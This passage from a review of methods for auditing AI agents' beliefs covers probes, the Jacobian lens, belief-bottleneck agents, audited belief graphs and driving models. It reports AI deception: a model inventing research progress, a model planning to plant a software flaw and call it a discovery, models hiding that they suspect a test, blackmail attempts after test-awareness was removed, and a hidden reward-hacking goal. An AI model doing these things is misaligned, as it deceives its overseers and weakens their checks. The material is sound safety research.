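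A test against known answers would expose a probe that had learned length, but not one that had learned what most people believe, if the test contains only questions that people can answer. Such a probe would pass on everyday facts and fail on the faked camera picture. For an audit, contrast-consistent search is better treated as a way to find candidate probes than as evidence that a probe detects belief.

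### Turning activations into text

More recent tools describe activations in words without needing an auditor to choose a question first. In 2025, Anthropic traced hidden steps of reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, as *J-Space* (2026) recalls. This kind of tracing produces graphs that show which internal features led to a particular output, but a person still has to work out what each feature means.

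In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. According to the abstract, evaluations showed that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

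This rewards the describer for including information that a person watching the output would miss. If an activation contains evidence of a faked picture, a description that omits it should make the rebuilt activation slightly less accurate. But the penalty may be tiny if that evidence is a small part of the activation. The describer could also add false details that don't affect the reconstruction, or use words in an unusual sense that only the model rebuilding the activation has learned. A good reconstruction is therefore weaker evidence than a correct answer would be.

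Noqta (2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not report it. This belief about the model's own situation is useful to log. Noqta does not report how often the descriptions were right.

### A list of words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper tool at Anthropic, the *Jacobian lens*. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. They first measured how a small change in a layer's activations affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gave one table of numbers, J, for each layer. The lens then calculates

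word scores = U × norm(J × h)

Here h is the activation, norm rescales the result, and U is the table the model uses to convert its final activations into scores for words. Averaging over many texts captures an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word, rather than its effect in one sentence.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the text, so an auditor who had only the output would have seen no sign of the calculation.

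They also checked whether the words shown by the lens affected the model's answers. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the activation pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, similar swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

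To see whether other parts of the activation would work as well, they split the representation of each concept into the part that the lens could express and the remainder. The first part carried only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. These results are strong evidence that the lens finds what the model can report. They also suggest that a natural language autoencoder's description could account for most of an activation and still omit the small part that determines the answer.

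### Knowledge that the lens misses

A model can use information that does not appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage about past events and asked it to predict the next word. It correctly used the past tense, but "past" was not among the lens's top words. When they instead asked the model to say when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens as the model read the same passage. The model had the information both times but put it into a reportable form only when the question required it.

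Much of what an agent does may be automatic in this way. A model that has practised disabling a check thousands of times might do so without the lens showing any word for it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim that watching the lens is enough to detect a harmful plan.

The word list also doesn't show how its words relate, as a sentence would. If it contains "diamond", "camera" and "fake", a reader can't tell whether the diamond or the camera picture is fake. Nor can a reader tell whether the model believes something is fake or plans to fake it, which is the distinction Chalmers wants thought logging to make. Each entry is a single token, so a concept that takes several words may be split up or missing. If a machine's concept has no human word, the lens cannot name it, and the mismatch in the vault example remains.

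### Reading beliefs while a model acts

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on transcripts of models carrying out tasks. In one case similar to the vault example, an auditing system told Claude Opus 4.5 to look up whatever interested it, then returned invented search results about Anthropic. As the model read these results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model's reply did not mention the results and described research progress that it had made up.

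The researchers knew that the results were false, so they could check the decoded belief against the truth, and it was correct. The model ignored the results, which was consistent with that belief. But it did not mention the belief in its reply to the user, and an auditor without the lens might have concluded that the model had overlooked the results.

In another case, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a flaw in some software, so it decided to add one and present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared in the lens as the model wrote that it would add the flaw, before its text contained any word suggesting deception. The word probably described the plan here, but an auditor needs the transcript to interpret it.

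Gurnee and colleagues ran the best test of whether a belief affected an action, using the blackmail scenario that Lynch and colleagues had introduced. Lynch and colleagues had compared runs, which couldn't show whether thinking the situation was a test made a model behave better. Gurnee and colleagues changed that belief directly by removing the activation patterns for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", from Sonnet 4.5. They ran the model 180 times with the change and 180 times without it.

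| | Unchanged model | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

This suggests that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail, though the model still refused in the great majority of runs. The reported comparison is with an unchanged model, so it doesn't show how often the model would attempt blackmail after removing 28 unrelated patterns. Removing the pattern for "fake" might also affect more than the model's belief about the test.

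Researchers can also check the lens on models they have trained to have a particular objective, because they know the right answer in advance. One such model tried to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and hid this aim. When it was given ordinary requests, such as one for a banana bread recipe, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

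A similar test shows how an auditor could read too much into such words. Researchers first trained a model on documents about cheating in programming tasks, then taught it to cheat by having it practice those tasks. After the document training alone, the lens already showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" prominently at the start of the model's answers. The words reflected a subject the model associated with its work, so they could not by themselves show an intention to cheat.

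Reading the lens takes only one multiplication by J and one by U for each layer, so a developer could record the top words before every action an agent takes. The published cases are detailed studies of selected moments in selected transcripts. Unlike the door robot's log, they do not give the probability of a stated fact at every step, and they do not give an error rate for the lens readings. Researchers could estimate that rate by giving an agent many tool results, some false, reading the lens before each action, and counting how often the readings distinguish the results the agent goes on to trust from those it rejects.

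## Agents built to act on a written belief state

A developer can make an agent write down its beliefs and give it no other memory of the past. This avoids having to use the Jacobian lens to search for beliefs in activations that nobody designed for people to read. The kitchen robot in Munich worked much like this, since its program chose actions based on the variables it logged. In several recent designs, developers try to do the same with language models, recording beliefs as sentences or database entries.

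### What a belief bottleneck guarantees

Suppose an agent calls a language model twice at each step. The first call updates the belief, and the second chooses an action:

- new belief = model(instructions, old belief, last action, what the agent then observed)
- action = model(instructions, new belief)

The second call receives nothing from the past except the belief, so

P(action | belief, everything that happened before) = P(action | belief)

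This arrangement is a *belief bottleneck*. Two runs that reach the same written belief give each action the same probability, whatever happened earlier. An earlier event can affect the action only by changing the written belief, so a log of the beliefs contains everything the agent carried forward. An auditor can rerun the second call from the log, or change one sentence of the belief and see whether the action changes.

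In principle, an agent can act on its belief state alone without losing anything it needs. A classical result in control theory is that the exact probabilities of the possible states contain everything from the past that the best decision requires. The door robot, for example, needs its belief of 0.82 but not the reading that produced it. A paragraph written by a language model is much less exact than those probabilities, so it may omit information the agent needs.

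The guarantee also covers only memory. The model's weights still shape the action, and they contain habits that never appear in the belief. A model that learned during training to switch off slow safety checks could do so when its written belief records only that the checks are slow. If the second call includes a new camera image, the image can affect the action without passing through the text. The model may also reason before it chooses an action, so the log should include that reasoning.

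Wording can also carry unintended information. "The digit is 4 or 7" and "the digit is 7 or 4" mean the same thing, but the model might try whichever digit comes first. Training could in theory teach the model to use such details as a private code. An auditor can look for this by paraphrasing the beliefs and checking whether the action probabilities change.

### ABBEL's written beliefs

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent with this kind of bottleneck. In the word game Wordle, the agent might guess "STARE" and learn that S, T and E are not in the hidden word, while A and R are in the right places. It adds these facts to a belief that already excludes C, O, N and Y. It then chooses its next guess based on the updated belief, without seeing the earlier guesses or the feedback on them.

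They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on 40 tasks in each of five games. Two were code-breaking games, two required asking questions to identify an object or a city, and one required diagnosing a customer's faulty product. Success fell by up to 17% for Gemini, 58% for R1 and 50% for V3 compared with agents that kept the full history. These are large losses for short games, though newer models may lose less.

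Many of the failures came from mistakes in updating the belief. In one game of Mastermind, the hidden code was 4518. R1's recorded belief was correct at first. It said that the code began with 45, followed by one digit from 1, 2 and 3 and one from 7 and 8, in either order. R1 guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and the other was not in the code. Only 4518, 4527 and 4537 fit both the belief and the feedback. But R1 cited earlier feedback that it had never received, and wrote down only 4527 and 4537.

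An auditor could find this mistake by redoing the update from the old belief, the guess and the feedback. R1 could not check its false memory because it no longer had the earlier feedback. The log should therefore keep every observation, even though the agent doesn't.

Errors in a short belief can also be harder to trace. In one guessing game where the answer was "waistcoat", R1's belief after 15 questions was a compact description of a strapless bridal top. Gemini's belief was also wrong, but it listed 15 separate claims, including that the garment had short sleeves, so an auditor could see which claim had led to the error.

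Lidayan and colleagues also tried agents that wrote beliefs while keeping the full history. R1 tended to ignore its written belief and reason again from the history. The belief is then recorded alongside the action without guiding it, yet the log of beliefs would look much the same as in ABBEL, where the past can affect the action only through the belief.

### Reducing the loss with training

Lidayan and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write better beliefs. In Combination Lock, a three-character code-breaking game, a program calculated which characters were still possible in each position and rewarded beliefs that matched. In a programming task, training rewarded beliefs that made the user's latest message easier to predict. The table shows the results for models that all had some training on the task, and the largest number of tokens each model had to handle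 at once.

| Task | Full history | Belief only | Belief only, with graded beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination Lock, wrong guesses | 9.7 (2,050 tokens) | 10.8 (1,050) | 9.0 (800) |
| Programming, hidden tests passed | 51.9% (1,408) | 45.5% (420) | 47.9% (601) |
| Answering 16 questions, correct answers | 3.63 (9,613) | 3.44 (1,039) | not tested |

Grading removed the loss in Combination Lock and a little over a third of it in programming. The Combination Lock comparison favours the bottleneck, though, because the agent with the full history did not get the extra training. That training relied on a program that could supply the correct belief, which few real tasks have.

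With the bottleneck and two calls per step, R1 wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens than with the full history in games where it performed equally well, because it no longer started by reviewing that history. Gemini wrote 48% more. No test lasted longer than 20 steps, so the effect of a mistake that stays in the belief state for hundreds of steps is unknown.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) updates the belief state outside the language model. Researchers specify the possible states and the update rules by hand, and the model can query the resulting belief. This prevents invented memories like R1's, but someone has to list every relevant state in advance. The paper uses the method to test whether an explicit belief helps an agent, but does not propose it for large tasks.

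ABBEL's training prompt also requires the model to leave future actions out of its belief, so an auditor finds no plan beyond the next action. The agent in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) makes a plan with several steps. To work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon, it plans to look up his pace and the distance, divide, and round the result. After each step, a program can check that the value it should produce is now among the agent's beliefs. This check does not test whether the value is correct. With a small model, the agent answered 5 of 53 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, in a single attempt, and 7 when it could retry after wrong answers. Lawton and colleagues attribute most of the failures to unreliable web searches and poor use of tools.

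### A graph of beliefs with a check on updates

An agent that reads websites and exchanges messages with other agents may encounter people or programs that try to mislead it. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose storing the agent's beliefs as a graph and checking every change. Each belief in their Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS) has five entries: its strength, its uncertainty, its supporting evidence, the reliability of its source, and a score for how open it is to manipulation. Links in the graph show how the beliefs depend on each other.

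A language model reads each incoming message and proposes an update. It may change a belief's strength, add a new belief, or merge two old ones. The software then traces the sources, so that five websites repeating one press release do not count as five independent sources. For a change in strength, it calculates the largest change it will allow:

B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Here Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty of the belief, and r measures how much the message relies on pressure, such as false urgency. The constant η scales the limit. Suppose η is 1, u is 0.3 and a message would raise a belief by 0.4. With good evidence and little pressure (Q = 0.8, r = 0.1), the limit is 0.50, so the software accepts the whole change. With poor evidence and heavy pressure (Q = 0.2, r = 0.8), the software reduces the change to 0.03. The software can also reject an update or hold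 it until someone verifies the source. A further check compares the total change in a belief with the total evidence, so that many small changes can't add up unnoticed.

Oddly, the factor 1 − u means that the less certain the agent is, the less it can learn from a message. At u = 1, a message could not change the belief's strength at all. Bayes' rule has the opposite effect. The door robot's belief moved furthest on the first reading, when the robot had no idea whether the door was open.

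Li and colleagues have tested a prototype but not a deployed system. In one test, a GPT-4o-mini agent faced 240 four-round attacks. Some attacks repeated one source's claim under several names.

| Protection | Unsafe updates accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| List of verified sources | 24 |
| EB-MAS without the checks for shared sources and accumulated change | 74 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 |

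The full system also allowed all 219 harmless updates that the agent had approved. But the attacks exploited the weaknesses that the two removed checks address, so the result is weaker evidence about other attacks. In an easier test with 400 attacks on the agent's choice of tools, EB-MAS and a plain list of trusted tools each stopped every attack. In a third test, with 1,013 deceptive requests with images, EB-MAS reduced unsafe responses from 68% to 8%. The paper also includes simulations, but these use random processes whose behaviour Li and colleagues assumed.

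In the tests of tools and images, the model first picked a tool or drafted a reply. The software then built a graph around that choice and used the graph to allow or block it. Because the graph was built after the choice, the model might have made the choice for reasons that never appeared in the graph. The check also relies on a language model to extract claims and evidence correctly from each message.

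### A ledger with proven rules

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes Agentic Redux, a design that comes with mathematical proofs. Language-model agents cannot change the shared record directly. Each agent sees part of the record and proposes changes to a central program, the *meta-agent*. The meta-agent works out the record that would result and checks it against a list of *invariants*, rules that must always hold. If they all hold, it makes the change; otherwise, it rejects the proposal or refers it to a person. Each decision adds one entry to a ledger, including the reason for any refusal.

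Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either amount fits the budget, but if the agents acted independently, they could spend both and exceed it by $5,000. The meta-agent approves the first proposal it considers and rejects the second.

Sterling designed the system for billing rules like Arizona's for drug tests. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result can have three detailed tests covered in 90 days. In Sterling's example, such a patient has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March, a quick screening test detects opioids, which moves him to a tier that covers one detailed test every seven days. A billing agent that still believes he is in the old tier would wrongly expect a second detailed test on 26 March to be covered. The meta-agent can see his new tier and refuse.

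The main proof is by induction. The invariants hold at the start, only the meta-agent can change the record, and it never makes a change that breaks an invariant. The invariants therefore hold after every step, even if the language models propose nonsense or an attacker controls them. A second theorem shows that the ledger gains exactly one entry per decision and that the system never alters old entries. A language model generated about 90% of the appendix of formal proofs, according to Sterling, who found errors in earlier versions. The details need an independent check before anyone relies on them, but the main argument is simple enough to follow without them.

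The theorems describe the program but don't cover every way of tampering with its files, so an outside party would still want something like an anchored hash chain. The theorems also depend on the *ontology*, a formal description of the things, processes and rules in a field. A human expert writes it, and a language model then derives the agents' roles and the invariants from it. If a rule is missing or wrong, the meta-agent will enforce the wrong policy. The meta-agent also has access only to the record, so if nobody enters the positive screening result, the patient stays in his old tier and the meta-agent approves the second test. A human supervisor can override the invariants, though the ledger records that decision too.

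The written record thus determines which changes can take effect, but not which changes the agents propose. An auditor can learn from the ledger why the meta-agent refused a test, but not why an agent wanted it. Both theorems would hold even for agents that never proposed anything useful. Sterling leaves for a later paper the question of whether the system gets its work done.

### Written reasoning in a driving model

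*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of its reasoning, and then plans a path of 64 points covering roughly the next six seconds. The path planner receives the images and recent motion as well as the text, so the text may influence the path but is not the planner's only source of information. The model could therefore write that it will stop for a pedestrian and still plan to drive on.

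The model learned to write explanations from labelled recordings of human driving. For most manoeuvres, the labellers chose a moment about half a second before the driver did something new, such as braking. They used the six seconds after that moment to see what the driver did, but looked for causes only in the two seconds before it, so that the explanations would not cite events the driver could not yet have seen. GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations and people wrote the rest. The explanations are still guesses, because nobody recorded the driver's reasons.

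NVIDIA then trained Alpamayo-R1 with rewards for good reasoning, a good path, and agreement between the reasoning and the path. Another AI model scored its reasoning 45% higher after this training, and its score for agreement rose by 37%. Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often. Unlike the untrained ABBEL agents, it wrote explanations without any reported loss of performance, but it had not given up any other information in exchange for them.

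### Scoring agreement between words and path

A program needs a simple rule to judge whether a path matches a sentence. In *WorkDrive* (2026), a model for driving through roadworks, the reward is

reward = format × consistency

The format score is 1 if the reasoning, the named manoeuvre and the path appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The consistency score compares the named manoeuvre with the average curvature of the path. This works for an ordinary turn, but a lane change to the left curves left and then right. The two curves can cancel out in the average, so the rule might classify a correct lane change as driving straight.

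*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) instead uses the end of the path, checking which side it reaches when the text commits to moving left or right. The study found that the stated direction did not reliably predict the path. This rule can miss some maneuvers, since a car that steers round a parked van and returns to its lane may end up on neither side. Longer sentences are even harder to check. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points out that reasoning often refers to things in the scene, while the path is only a list of coordinates. To check "stop behind the white car", a monitor needs the white car's position.

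Even a good match between the written reasoning and the path doesn't show that the reasoning affected the path. *Drive the Thoughts* cites an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs. The path changed 5.3 times as much when the reasoning also changed, so a change in the reasoning is a useful warning sign. But a disturbance that hides a pedestrian could change both the reasoning and the path without either affecting the other.

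A better test is to change the text and keep the images the same. If the path does not change, it may not depend on the explanation that the auditor reads.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead described changes to the scene in words. They asked models what was causing the car's behaviour and what would happen if, for instance, a green light were red. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. The driving models also had to plan paths for the altered scenes. Most either over-reacted to the change or kept to their original path, and those that answered the questions better did not plan better paths. With only ten driving models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but it gives no reason to treat a good explanation as evidence of a good plan.

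### What training for agreement improves

A reward for agreement can change the path to fit the words, or the words to fit the path. Consider a model approaching a red light:

| Written reasoning | Path | Do they agree? | Is the reasoning true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light is red, so stop | stops | yes | yes |
| The light is green, so continue | continues | yes | no |
| The light is red, so stop | continues | no | yes |

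A model in the third row can earn the reward by stopping or by writing that the light is green. If it learns to write that the light is green, the log no longer contains the contradiction an auditor could have spotted before training, because the false explanation matches the dangerous action.

NVIDIA's separate rewards for reasoning and for the path should discourage this. However, an AI judge scored the reasoning in both training and evaluation, so part of the 45% gain could come from the model learning what such judges prefer. The 37% gain in agreement does not show whether the path or the reasoning text changed.

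*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that discourages a model from ignoring its written reasoning. The reward compares the probability the model assigns to its path after its own reasoning with the probability it assigns to the same path after reasoning for a different manoeuvre. A model that ignores the text assigns the same probability both times and gets no reward. But the reward doesn't check the reasoning or the path against the correct path, so a model that always misreads red lights as green could still score well. Developers need a separate test of whether the reasoning is true.

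### Using a bottleneck where it matters most

A developer who can't accept ABBEL's loss of performance could still use its bottleneck as a test. The agent would keep its full history and also write a belief at every step, and a second copy of the model would choose an action from the belief alone. If both choose the same action, the belief is enough to account for it, even if the agent relied on the history. When the choices repeatedly differ, the belief has probably left out something important. The developer should run each copy several times, because two copies can also differ by chance.

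For actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database, the developer could let the agent proceed only if the second copy chooses the same action. The agent would sometimes stop when it should have gone ahead, because it had left a good reason out of its written belief. But a person could then ask for that reason before the agent deleted anything, and the answer would go into the log.
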